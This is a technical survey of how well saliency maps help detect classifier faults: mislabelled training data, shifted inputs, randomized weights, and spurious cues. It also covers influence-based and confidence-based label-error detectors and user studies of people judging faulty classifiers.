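In 2020 Adebayo and colleagues flipped the labels of 860 of their 8,600 training photographs of birds and dogs (10 per cent). The resulting network had a test accuracy of 88 per cent, compared with 94 per cent for a network trained on correct labels. For mislabelled images, they compared this network's saliency map with that of a network trained on the same image with its correct label. The structural similarity (SSIM) between the two maps was between 0.73 and 0.99 for every method tested. They concluded that the maps might be ineffective for finding mislabelled examples.

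It isn't clear how many of the wrong labels the network had learned. Its training accuracy was 93.2 per cent (the appendix gives 94.2). If this measures agreement with the given labels, a network that recognised every animal correctly would have scored 90 per cent, so this one must have reproduced at least 32 per cent of the wrong labels. When the network still classifies a mislabelled dog as a dog, there is little for a saliency map to reveal. The SSIM results don't separate these images from those where the network had learned the mistake.

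### Why one label barely changes a map

A map depends on the image $x$ and the network's weights $\theta$, so a label can affect it only by changing the weights during training. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, give a way to estimate how much. Let $L(z, \theta)$ be the loss on a training example $z = (x, y)$, which is high when the network gives the label $y$ a low probability. Training finds the weights $\hat\theta$ that minimise the average loss over all $n$ examples, so the gradient of the average is zero there. If $z$ receives a small extra weight $\epsilon$, the minimum shifts by some $\Delta$. To a first approximation, the gradient is zero again when

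$$H\Delta + \epsilon\,\nabla_\theta L(z, \hat\theta) = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \Delta = -\epsilon\, H^{-1} \nabla_\theta L(z, \hat\theta)$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. Changing a label from $y$ to $y'$ amounts to removing the old example ($\epsilon = -1/n$) and adding the new one ($\epsilon = 1/n$):

$$\Delta\theta \approx -\frac{1}{n} H^{-1}\Big[\nabla_\theta L\big((x, y'), \hat\theta\big) - \nabla_\theta L\big((x, y), \hat\theta\big)\Big]$$

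With 8,600 examples, the factor in front is about 0.0001, so changing one label usually changes the weights very little. Similar maps are therefore likely, but not guaranteed, because the formula assumes that the loss has a single minimum, which is not true of deep networks, and because a large network can memorise individual images.

The 2020 comparison also seems to have involved all 860 wrong labels at once. But if the flips were random, they hardly changed the task. Nine in ten dogs still had the label "dog", so the best answer for a dog was still "dog", with a probability of 0.9 instead of nearly 1. Two networks that learn to tell the same animals apart may well rely on similar parts of the image.

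Even a complete reversal of the network's answer need not change its gradient map. The network ends in a sigmoid function, which turns a score $s$ into a probability $p$ between 0 and 1. If $p$ is the probability of "bird", that of "dog" is $1 - p$, and

$$\left|\frac{\partial (1-p)}{\partial x_i}\right| = \left|-\frac{\partial p}{\partial x_i}\right| = \left|\frac{\partial p}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

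One reviewer of the paper by Adebayo and colleagues asked which class the maps explained when the prediction was wrong. For this network's gradient map, the choice of class makes no difference because the absolute gradient is the same for both.

Another reviewer suggested explaining the loss instead of the output. This sounds promising because the loss depends on the label. With $y = 1$ for a bird and 0 for a dog, however, the gradient of the usual loss for such a network is

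$$\left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}\right| = |p - y| \cdot \left|\frac{\partial s}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

Suppose the network gives "bird" a probability of 0.9. The map of the loss is then nine times as bright for the label "dog" as for the label "bird", but the pattern is identical. Rescaling the maps to a range from 0 to 1, as Adebayo and colleagues did before computing SSIM, would remove the difference in brightness. All the information about the label is in $|p - y|$, which anyone can compute without a map. With more than two classes, the label also affects the pattern, so the reviewer's suggestion might work better there.

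### What a map would have to show

The high SSIM alone doesn't prove that the maps are useless. Adebayo and colleagues don't report rank correlations for this test, and these can be low even when SSIM is high. In another of their tests, they compared gradient maps of the same pictures from two networks, one trained on clothing and the other on handwritten digits. The maps had an SSIM of 0.70 but a rank correlation of only 0.001. Maps with an SSIM of 0.73 could therefore rank the pixels by importance in almost unrelated orders. But a different ranking wouldn't necessarily reveal the wrong label, because two networks trained on correct labels can also rank pixels differently.

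Someone looking for wrong labels has no second network to compare with, so the maps would help only if those of mislabelled images differed recognisably from those of correctly labelled images in the same network. For example, the map of a dog labelled "bird" might show the dog's head as evidence against the label, or highlight an odd patch of background that the network used to memorise the image. Researchers could test for such differences by training a detector on both kinds of map, as Cardozo and colleagues did for planted cues.

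But someone already looking at a dog labelled "bird" doesn't need a map to see the mistake. The hard part is deciding which of the 8,600 images to look at, and that requires a number for each image. Maps might be more useful for X-rays, where the right label isn't obvious.

Maps haven't clearly helped people with much more severe labelling faults either. In *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023) found no significant benefit from maps when people chose between a sound model and one whose whole positive class was mislabelled. Participants in the 2020 user study rejected a model trained on random labels mainly because of its predictions.

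### Self-influence

The influence formula also provides a number for ranking images. By the chain rule, removing an example $z$ from the training set changes the loss on that same example by about

$$L(z, \hat\theta_{-z}) - L(z, \hat\theta) \approx \frac{1}{n}\, \nabla_\theta L(z, \hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z, \hat\theta)$$

The right-hand side without the $1/n$ is the example's self-influence (some papers define it with the opposite sign). It measures how much the network's fit to an example depends on having trained on that example. Self-influence is high for a dog labelled "bird", because little else in the training set supports that label, and low for a typical bird labelled "bird", which the network would recognise from the other birds.

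For a network with one sigmoid output, the self-influence formula contains the factor $(p - y)^2$. If the network gives a picture a probability of 0.9 for "bird", this factor is 0.01 with the label "bird" and 0.81 with the label "dog", so the wrong label raises the self-influence 81-fold. But if the network has memorised the wrong label and gives "bird" a probability of 0.02, the factor drops to 0.0004 and no longer signals the error.

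Koh and Liang tested self-influence on 4,147 emails labelled as spam or not spam, after flipping 10 per cent of the labels. Checking the emails with the highest self-influence first found the flipped labels faster than checking those with the highest loss first. They used logistic regression, a simple model that fits the formula's assumptions much better than a deep network does.

For deep networks, Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, proposed TracIn, which avoids the matrix $H$. It uses copies of the weights, $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_k$, saved during training. With $\eta_i$ the step size of the training procedure at that point, an example's influence on itself is

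$$\text{TracIn}(z, z) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \eta_i\, \big\|\nabla_\theta L(z, \theta_i)\big\|^2$$

TracIn's sum includes early copies of the network, so it can preserve evidence from before the network memorised a wrong label. Pruthi and colleagues changed 10 per cent of the labels in CIFAR-10 to the wrong class that a trained network scored highest. More than 80 per cent of the changed labels were in the top 20 per cent of the TracIn ranking, compared with less than half for influence functions, which the team computed only for the last layer.

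In a pilot test on flipped labels, Adebayo and colleagues used self-influence for 50 examples and had to check an average of 11 per cent of the training set, or about 950 images. If this is the average position of the wrong labels in the ranking, a random order would give 50 per cent and a perfect one 5 per cent. They report a standard error of 5.9, but the standard error for 50 positions with a mean of 11 per cent can't exceed about 4.5 percentage points, so the reported figure may be a standard deviation. They call the approach promising but say it needs much more testing. The pilot didn't compare self-influence with the loss, which is much easier to compute.

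An example with high self-influence is unusual, but its label may still be correct, so a person has to check the image. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) ranked the original MNIST handwritten digits by self-influence, and many of those at the top were ambiguous or badly distorted.

### Finding wrong labels in 2025 and 2026

Many current detectors use the network's confidence. Confident learning, one of the best known, trains several networks, each on part of the data, so that every image gets a prediction from a network that was not trained on it. For each class, it then averages the predicted probability of that class over the images labelled with it. An image counts as a likely error if its predicted probability for a class other than its label exceeds that class's average. One version uses these counts to estimate how many labels in each class are wrong, then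 flags that many images in the class, choosing those whose labels have the lowest predicted probability.

Pickler, Kamassury and Silva (2025), in *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods*, compared 25 detectors. The one that did best overall averages the network's probabilities over all rounds of training. With $\bar p_k$ the average probability of class $k$, it ranks images by

$$\max_{k \neq y} \log \bar p_k - \log \bar p_y$$

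This measure is positive if, on average, the network scored another class higher than the label. The table gives the percentage of wrong labels each detector missed after flagging as many images as there were wrong labels. CIFAR-10N is CIFAR-10 with labels from human annotators.

| Images | Share of labels that are wrong | Loss at the end of training | Confident learning | Averaged probabilities |
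|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, random errors | 20% | 9.0 | 9.3 | 7.2 |
| CIFAR-10N, fewer errors | 9% | 33.9 | 37.4 | 23.4 |
| CIFAR-10N, more errors | 40% | 15.8 | 16.5 | 12.6 |
| Clothing1M | 38% | 32.3 | 38.4 | 28.4 |
| Food-101N | 19% | 43.8 | 44.7 | 35.1 |

A random choice would miss 91 per cent of the errors in the second row and 60 per cent in the third, so the two rows aren't directly comparable. Still, all three detectors missed far more of the real errors in Food-101N than of the random errors in CIFAR-10, although the two datasets had similar shares of wrong labels. Tests with random flips, like the one in 2020, may therefore make the task look too easy.

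Pickler and colleagues mostly stopped training before networks had memorised many wrong labels. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, studied what happens when someone receives only a finished network that has memorised 99 to 100 per cent of them. Their method looks at how each weight would have to change to lower the loss on an image. If $g(y)$ is the gradient with respect to the weights when the image has label $y$, they keep only its relative pattern:

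$$q(y) = \frac{|g(y)|}{\|g(y)\|_1}$$

Memorising a label shrinks the gradient but largely preserves this pattern. For a cat labelled "dog", the pattern combines the network's response to a cat with the error signal for the label "dog", so it doesn't match the average pattern of either class well. The method finds the other class whose average pattern matches best and recomputes the image's pattern with that class as the label. If the new pattern matches the new class better than the original pattern matched the original class, the method flags the image.

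Li and colleagues measured by AUC how well different scores separated wrong from right labels in CIFAR-10N:

| Score | 9% wrong | 40% wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Loss, finished network | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Self-influence, finished network | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Gradient pattern, finished network | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| TracIn, five saved copies | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| Loss after two rounds of training | 0.99 | 0.98 |

Self-influence was no better than the loss, as expected if both shrink when the network fits the wrong label. The loss after two rounds of training did about as well as the gradient pattern or better, so anyone who controls the training can get good results with a very simple score. For someone who has only the finished network, the gradient pattern is clearly the better choice. With 40 per cent of labels wrong, it flagged 72 per cent of the errors, and 97 per cent of its flags were correct. Retraining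 without the flagged images raised test accuracy by an average of 11.6 points across 22 combinations of datasets and networks.

*Adaptive Label Error Detection* (Chaudhry, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that uses a network's intermediate features to find mislabelled medical images. The detector models each class's features as a Gaussian distribution and tests whether an image fits another class better than the one it is labelled with. It found markedly more label errors than established methods without a loss of precision. In one example, fine-tuning a network on the corrected labels reduced its test errors by 33.8 per cent.

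Wrong labels in test sets cause a different problem, because they make correct predictions count as mistakes. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) used a human relabelling of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, where 11.1 per cent of the original labels are wrong. Of the images that all 66 classifiers in one group got "wrong", 61 per cent were mislabelled. Of the same number of images chosen for the classifiers' lowest average confidence in the label, 58 per cent were mislabelled. Either list is a good place to start checking, but the first contains only about a fifth of all the wrong labels.

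None of the detectors that Pickler, Li, Chaudhry and their colleagues describe uses pixel attribution maps. The gradient-pattern method is the most similar, but it scores weights and uses the label to calculate those scores. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* combines pixel maps with influence scores, but to explain a wrong prediction rather than to find wrong labels. When a network mistook a sheep for a dog, influence scores identified the training images most responsible, one of which showed both animals. A map then highlighted the dog in that image as the source of the mistake. In this example, the map helped explain why a training image was harmful, but only after the influence scores had found it.

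## Shifted test inputs and overwritten weights

A classifier trained on clean images and correct labels can still fail if someone gives it the wrong kind of image or a coding error overwrites its weights. The tests for both faults again compare saliency maps from two models.

### One garment, four models

In 2020, Adebayo and colleagues studied what happens to saliency maps when a model is given the wrong kind of image. Their test images came from Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small grey pictures of clothing on a black background. They trained one network on these pictures and two more of the same design, one on handwritten digits and one on pictures of birds and dogs. The fourth model was VGG-16, a larger network trained on ImageNet. For 190 garments, they compared the clothing model's map with each of the other models' maps of the same garment. The table gives results for five of the 15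 methods, with SSIM first and rank correlation second.

| Method | Digit model | Birds-and-dogs model | ImageNet model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.70 / 0.00 | 0.70 / 0.00 | 0.57 / 0.00 |
| Input-Gradient | 0.71 / 0.00 | 0.72 / 0.00 | 0.64 / 0.00 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.81 / 0.51 | 0.82 / 0.08 | 0.80 / 0.25 |
| VarGrad | 0.92 / 0.37 | 0.93 / 0.25 | 0.87 / 0.03 |
| SmoothGrad Squared | 0.49 / 0.37 | 0.55 / 0.43 | 0.50 / −0.01 |

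Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps look alike but rank the pixels in unrelated orders. They describe the similarity as especially strong for the ImageNet model, but their figures show the opposite. Twelve of the 15 methods had their lowest SSIM on that model, and only PatternNet had its highest.

An earlier paper helps to explain why the outlines match. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, worked out the gradient of a very simple network, which slides one filter of 3 by 3 weights $w_{kl}$ over the image, applies a ReLU and adds up the results. With $a_{ij} = 1$ where the filter's output is positive and 0 elsewhere, the gradient at a pixel is

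$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{l=-1}^{1} a_{i+k,\,j+l}\, w_{kl}$$

In a flat area, all the neighbouring $a$ are the same, so every pixel gets the same gradient. At an edge they differ, so the gradient changes. Edges therefore show up even if the filter's weights are random. Adebayo and colleagues only suggest that something similar happens in deeper networks.

The rank correlations near zero are harder to explain, because two maps that share an outline should give roughly the same pixels high scores. The most likely reason is that the ranking used signed scores. Input-Gradient gives every black pixel a score of zero in both models, if the software stores black as zero. If half of the picture is black and the scores elsewhere are unrelated, the rank correlation is 0.86 with absolute scores but 0 with signed scores, because the black pixels then fall in the middle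 of the order. This explanation fits the results for VarGrad and SmoothGrad Squared, which cannot produce negative scores and reached correlations of 0.25 to 0.43 with two of the three models. If it is right, a correlation of zero means that the models differ in whether a pixel raises or lowers the class score, though the same pixels may still matter most in both.

The experiment keeps the picture fixed and changes the model. Someone running a digit classifier instead has one model and many pictures, which may include a shirt. Saliency maps would help them if the model's maps of unfamiliar pictures differed recognisably from its maps of familiar ones, but the experiment does not test this. A direct test could train a detector to tell the two kinds of map apart. It would also need a second detector, trained only on the pictures, for comparison, because the first could identify a shirt just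 from its outline in the map.

Denain and Steinhardt came closer to this with networks trained without one class, but their anomaly scores needed normal networks for comparison and did not reliably pick out images of the missing class. In the 2020 user study, participants rejected a model tested on dog breeds absent from its training data because it predicted the wrong labels, not because of its maps.

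### Overwriting a network from the top

The test for damaged weights comes from the 2018 paper. It starts from a trained network and the map of one image:

1. Replace the weights of the last layer, the one nearest the output, with random numbers.
2. Compute the map of the same image again and compare it with the original.
3. Do the same with the next layer down, and continue until the whole network is random.

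Randomizing the weights in the last layer is enough to ruin the network's predictions, so a saliency map that stays the same afterward cannot explain how the network makes its predictions.

Adebayo and colleagues overwrote the weights of an Inception v3 network in 17 stages. The gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed, while the Guided Backprop and Guided Grad-CAM maps did not. In the Integrated Gradients and Input-Gradient maps, a bird remained visible after several stages, but the signed rank correlation fell to zero almost immediately. Both methods multiply gradients by the pixel values, so the bird's shape comes from the photograph.

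They also computed Guided Backprop maps of a hand X-ray from two networks, one trained to estimate bone age and one with entirely random weights, and the maps were virtually indistinguishable. This example may overstate the failure, because Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, confirmed a bug in the 2018 code that kept Guided Backprop maps identical even when the early layers changed. They still found that the maps did not respond to changes in the later layers.

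In 2020 Adebayo and colleagues repeated the test on VGG-16 with more methods. The maps from six methods barely changed when the higher layers became random: Guided Backprop, Deconvnet, PatternNet, PatternAttribution, Deep Taylor decomposition (a relative of LRP) and one of the two versions of LRP. Participants in the user study did reject a model with an overwritten last layer, but again because of its predictions.

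### Why later layers drop out of the map

Sixt and colleagues give a proof for one family of these methods. It covers the $z^+$ rule, a version of LRP that passes on only positive contributions:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{\max(0,\, a_i w_{ij})}{\sum_k \max(0,\, a_k w_{kj})}\, R_j$$

Each layer thus multiplies the relevance by a matrix $Z_l$ without negative entries. If $v$ is the vector that selects the class to explain, the map is

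$$R = Z_1 Z_2 \cdots Z_n\, v$$

Sixt and colleagues prove that an endless product of non-negative matrices converges to a matrix of rank one, $c\gamma^\top$, if the matrices approach a limit that has no column of zeros and no two columns at right angles. For any $v$, the result is then

$$c\,\gamma^\top v = (\gamma^\top v)\, c$$

The part in brackets is a single number, so the class and the last layers can change only the size or sign of the scores, not the pattern $c$. Software normally rescales maps before displaying them, which removes the difference in size.

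A small invented example shows how fast this can happen. Suppose that every layer has two neurons and uses the matrix

$$Z = \begin{pmatrix} 0.7 & 0.4 \\ 0.3 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

For one class, all the relevance starts at the first neuron, and for another class at the second.

| Layers passed | Relevance for class 1 | Relevance for class 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 1 | 0.70, 0.30 | 0.40, 0.60 |
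| 2 | 0.61, 0.39 | 0.52, 0.48 |
| 5 | 0.572, 0.428 | 0.570, 0.430 |

The two classes end with almost the same map, even though they began with opposite relevance. Each layer mixes the relevance again, and without negative numbers nothing can restore a difference that the mixing has evened out.

Real networks have a limited number of layers, and convolutional layers mix more slowly than fully connected ones because each neuron connects only to a small area. Sixt and colleagues therefore measured the effect by sending pairs of random relevance vectors back through trained networks. With most of the modified methods, the vectors ended up pointing in almost the same direction (a cosine similarity of at least 0.99). On one photograph, the $z^+$ maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were practically identical.

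DeepLIFT, which propagates differences from a reference image, passed the tests by Sixt and colleagues. It treats positive and negative contributions separately but lets them influence each other. When the researchers removed this interaction, DeepLIFT converged too, as the theory predicts.

The theorem covers only methods that use the $z^+$ rule, though Adebayo and colleagues cited it in 2020 as if it covered all the methods that had failed. Sixt and colleagues base their argument about PatternNet on how it estimates its patterns, and their argument about PatternAttribution mostly on measurements. Guided Backprop and Deconvnet apply a ReLU to the backward signal, so their calculation is not a product of fixed matrices. Sixt and colleagues call this a different failure.

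Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, offer an explanation that includes Guided Backprop. Take a network with one hidden layer and random weights. Let $w_i$ be the input weights of neuron $i$ and $v_i$ its weight in the class score. Guided Backprop computes

$$R(x) = \sum_{i:\; w_i \cdot x > 0} \max(0, v_i)\, w_i$$

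The sum includes only neurons whose weight vectors have a positive dot product with the image $x$. If there are many such neurons, the components of their weights perpendicular to $x$ cancel, leaving a vector in the direction of $x$, so the map is a copy of the image. The ordinary gradient has $v_i$ in place of $\max(0, v_i)$. Because $v_i$ is negative as often as it is positive, the components along $x$ cancel too, leaving noise. Zheng and colleagues prove the result only for a single hidden layer with random weights and support the extension to deep networks with experiments.

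### Objections to the test

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the choice of task can determine the test's outcome. A picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing but the digit, so a random network's map may highlight it, and the trained network's map should too. The two maps are then similar even if the saliency method works perfectly.

Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks in which the correct map differs from the map a random network would produce. In one task, a digit appears with a rectangle, a circle or no added shape. One network learns to name the digit, and another learns to name the shape. In another task, two small photographs appear together, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determines the label. In their examples, Guided Backprop and the gradient both highlighted the relevant object, while the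 maps of random networks highlighted both objects. They conclude that the test gives no reason to prefer the gradient.

These examples refute the claim that Guided Backprop ignores the model altogether, but not the narrower finding about the later layers. The random networks in the comparison also had different early layers, so a method that depended only on the early layers could produce the same result.

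In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022), Binder, Weber and colleagues, several of whom helped to invent LRP, raise two further objections. One is that the score, SSIM, is close to zero for two unrelated noise maps with enough variation, so a method that outputs pure noise gets an excellent result. Gradients in deep networks resemble noise, which gives gradient-based methods an advantage unrelated to how well they explain the model.

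The other objection is that overwriting the top layers leaves much of the network intact. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, no set of weights above them can make the output depend on it, and a correct map should leave the lake dark both before and after the overwriting. Strong signals from the lower layers also tend to stay influential. Binder and colleagues proved that if one group of neurons is at least five times as active as another group of the same size, random weights give the weaker group the larger total contribution at most about 6 per cent of the time. In networks with skip connections, which carry signals past a layer unchanged, overwriting a layer left even the class scores correlated with their original values.

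They also blurred the highest-scoring regions of a photograph and measured how far the prediction fell. Guided Backprop and several versions of LRP did much better on this test than gradient-based methods. This does not prove that the maps follow the model, because classifiers of ordinary photographs mostly rely on the object, and a map that traces the object might do well without using the later layers.

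Binder and colleagues accept the test as a yes-or-no check and reject it only as a way to rank methods that pass. Their argument against ranking is convincing, but it doesn't defend the $z^+$ rule, because the nearly identical maps for the cat and the spaniel came from a trained network with all its weights intact. The argument also doesn't make maps more useful for finding overwritten weights. If a faithful map should change little when the top layers are random, it will give little sign that those layers were overwritten.

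### Revised tests

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the test in two ways. Smooth MPRT averages the maps of 50 noisy copies of the image before each comparison, to remove the advantage of noisy methods. Efficient MPRT drops the comparison between maps. It sorts the scores of a map into bins, computes the entropy $\xi$ of the resulting histogram, and measures how much it rises when the whole network becomes random:

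$$q = \frac{\xi(\text{random network}) - \xi(\text{trained network})}{\xi(\text{trained network})}$$

With Smooth MPRT, gradient-based methods did worse, but the largest gap in SSIM between methods on VGG-16 shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34. With Efficient MPRT, Guided Backprop ranked above the gradient and SmoothGrad. All the methods' maps changed to some degree, so all passed the yes-or-no check, but Hedström and colleagues judge that they all did poorly in absolute terms.

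The new ranking has its own weakness, because a histogram does not record where the scores are. If random weights moved every score to a different pixel, the map would change completely and $q$ would be zero. Efficient MPRT did not always rank random maps last either. In a check of the tests' own reliability, where 1 is perfect, the revised versions scored 0.53 to 0.74 and the original scored 0.52 to 0.69.

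Researchers still use the original test, but more cautiously. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes it as necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass and still be uninformative in practice. Whether a method passes can also depend entirely on the similarity score used. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) reports that after the last three layers of VGG-16 were randomized, maps from its own method, SplitLRP, had a rank correlation of about 1.00 with the originals but an SSIM of only 0.45 to 0.56. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), the built-in map of a vision transformer kept a cosine similarity of 0.963 with the original after all the weights were randomized, but its rank correlation turned negative, and the top tenth of its patches overlapped with the original top tenth barely more than expected by chance.

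## What people decide when they see the maps

The measurements described so far compare maps with masks, with other maps or with a network's behaviour. In practice, a map is useful only if it helps the person looking at it make a better decision. Researchers have tested this by showing people a faulty classifier and asking whether they would use it, what it relies on, or what it will answer next.

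### Huskies, wolves and snow

The most hopeful result comes from a wolf classifier that Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained badly, on 20 photographs with snow behind every wolf and behind none of the huskies. On 60 more photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light area at the bottom of the picture, regardless of what the animal looked like.

The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten photographs with the classifier's answers, eight of which were right. The two mistakes were on photographs of a wolf without snow and a husky on snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with LIME explanations and answered the questions again.

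| | Before the explanations | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or the background as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

At least 13 students named the snow only after seeing the explanations, which is far too many to be chance. But no group looked at the photographs twice without explanations, and being asked the same questions again may make people think they missed something the first time. Twelve students had already thought of the snow from the predictions alone, which was possible because both mistakes pointed to it.

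Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, repeated the experiment with the missing comparison groups. They recruited 242 crowd workers and split them into eight groups. Six groups saw maps from different attribution methods, one saw no maps, and one saw sham maps from an image filter that highlights conspicuous areas without using the classifier. In each of three rounds, participants studied five photographs with the classifier's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new photographs without maps. The classifier misclassified about half of the photographs, so someone who just named the animal would score about 50 per cent.

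| Maps shown while learning | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.7% | 66.2% | 62.9% |
| Sham maps | 53.3% | 61.0% | 61.4% |
| Gradient | 53.9% | 69.6% | 73.3% |
| Input-Gradient | 65.8% | 63.3% | 67.9% |
| Integrated Gradients | 67.4% | 72.8% | 73.2% |
| SmoothGrad | 68.7% | 75.3% | 78.0% |
| Occlusion | 71.0% | 75.7% | 78.1% |
| Grad-CAM | 77.6% | 85.7% | 84.1% |

People did significantly better with Grad-CAM, Occlusion and SmoothGrad maps than with no maps. Sham maps didn't help, so the benefit can't come from people paying more attention when given something extra to look at. This is the best evidence that attribution maps can teach people which false cue a classifier uses.

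This result doesn't carry over to every task. Colin and colleagues ran the same experiment with leaves from two plant families that are hard to tell apart by shape. The gradient map, one of the least useful for the huskies, was now among the best, along with SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients. In a third experiment, a network trained on ImageNet had to distinguish kit foxes from red foxes, which it often confused, and no method helped people predict its answers. Colin and colleagues suggest that a map shows which part of the image the network uses but not what it detects there. The location is enough if the choice is between snow and grass, but not if the map highlights the ears of two similar foxes. They found that maps were less useful when the highlighted areas of the two classes looked more alike, but their explanation is tentative because they tested only three tasks.

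They also found methods that did well on the usual pixel-deletion test were no more useful to people, and were sometimes less useful.

### Quality testers for a dog classifier

In their 2020 study, Adebayo and colleagues asked people to decide whether a classifier should be used, which is a different task from predicting its answers. They recruited 54 people through a university mailing list, more than 80 per cent of whom had some experience with machine learning. The participants played quality testers at a start-up that sells animal classifiers. They saw dogs of four breeds at a time, each with the classifier's answer and a map, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether the classifier was ready for customers. They also chose one of four prepared reasons for their rating or wrote their own.

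The classifier had to distinguish ten breeds, and there were five conditions:

- a normal model;
- a model whose last layer had random weights;
- a model trained on random labels;
- a cue-reliant model, trained on images in which each breed had its own background (beagles in a canyon, pugs on a highway) and tested on images of the same kind;
- a normal model tested on breeds it had never learned.

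The maps came from three methods. These are the mean ratings for the normal and the cue-reliant model:

| Maps | Normal model | Cue-reliant model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3.88 | 2.35 | 1.53 |
| SmoothGrad | 3.77 | 1.98 | 1.79 |
| Integrated Gradients | 2.81 | 3.05 | −0.24 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that people failed to identify defective models using the maps and relied mainly on the predictions. This is too negative for the cue-reliant model. With two of the three types of map, participants rated it more than 1.5 points below the normal model on a scale that spans four points. With all three types, most participants explained their rating by saying that the map did not highlight the part of the image they expected. Wrong predictions could hardly have been the reason, because the dogs appeared on the backgrounds the model had learned, where it should have been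 mostly right. However, the ratings varied widely, and some participants would still have sold the model.

But the maps may not have caused the lower ratings. No group rated the models without maps, and testers saw ordinary photographs of dogs for the normal model but dogs on replaced backgrounds for the cue-reliant one. A tester who keeps seeing pugs on the same highway might become suspicious without any map. The published significance tests don't settle this, because they compare the three types of map for each model rather than the two models for each type of map.

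Integrated Gradients did not help people tell the models apart. Both of its ratings are close to 3, the middle of the scale, as one would expect if people could not make sense of the maps. Yet in the computed test on birds and dogs, Integrated Gradients matched the strict background mask better than any of the other 14 methods. That test used a different network and different images, but the contrast still suggests that the map with the best score may not be the one people can use.

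The other three faults were easy to detect without maps, so the results show little about whether maps help. A network trained on random labels, or one with a random last layer, should name about one dog in ten correctly. When the dogs belong to breeds that the model never learned, every answer is wrong. Anyone who knows the breeds can reject these models by reading the answers, and the participants mostly did. Random labels are also a much more severe fault than the 10 per cent of wrong labels in the study's computed test. The study therefore does not show whether people would notice the milder fault, or whether maps would help them notice it.

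The figures for random labels also contain an error. Adebayo and colleagues report a median rating of 2 with SmoothGrad but a mean of 1.31. A median of 2 means that at least half of the ratings are 2 or higher, and no rating can be below 1, so the mean must be at least 1.5. They probably mixed up SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients, because the reported mean for Integrated Gradients was 1.94 and the median was 1. Either way, the participants clearly rejected the model.

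### Warned and unwarned users

The 2022 study by Adebayo and colleagues added a group that saw no explanations. The researchers also warned some participants, chosen at random, about possible false cues. Of the 200 people recruited, about half had trained a machine learning model before, and a quarter had no familiarity with the subject. The task was again to rate a dog classifier from 1 to 5.

The three types of explanation were SmoothGrad maps, TCAV scores and influence functions. TCAV scores measure how sensitive a class is to a concept such as floppy ears, and influence functions pick out the training images that mattered most for a prediction. A control group saw only the predictions. The table gives the median ratings, with an asterisk for results that Adebayo and colleagues found statistically significant.

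| Explanation | Normal model, unwarned | Cue-reliant model, unwarned | Normal model, warned | Cue-reliant model, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4* | 3* | 4* | 3 |
| TCAV | 4* | 3* | 3 | 2* |
| Influence functions | 3* | 3* | 3 | 3 |

Only the group that had received the warning and saw TCAV scores gave the cue-reliant model a median rating below the middle of the scale. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that only TCAV is effective, and only when the user knows about the cue.

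This standard counts an explanation as effective only if people reject the model outright. Unwarned participants who saw no explanations gave the cue-reliant model a median rating of 4, while those who saw SmoothGrad maps gave it a 3, which was significantly lower. Both groups gave the normal model a 4. If a hospital used only models rated 4 or higher, the median SmoothGrad rating would have excluded the cue-reliant model and the median control rating would have let it in. The normal model would have been accepted either way. If the hospital used every model that people did not actively reject, it would have accepted both models based on either group's ratings. Whether the maps worked therefore depends on what happens to a model that people are unsure about, and for a medical device, doubt should be enough to prompt another check.

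A lower rating for the faulty model is not enough by itself, because an explanation can also make people more cautious about everything. This seems to have happened with influence functions, whose unwarned users gave both models a 3. What matters is how much larger the gap between the two models is with explanations than without them. With $N$ the median for the normal model and $C$ the median for the cue-reliant one,

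$$\text{gain} = (N - C)_{\text{with explanation}} - (N - C)_{\text{without}}$$

Without a warning, the gain is $(4 - 3) - (4 - 4) = 1$ for SmoothGrad, 1 for TCAV and 0 for influence functions. With a warning, the gains are 2, 2 and 1, respectively. By this measure, SmoothGrad helped as much as TCAV in both groups. Among warned users, those shown TCAV rated both models one point lower than those shown SmoothGrad.

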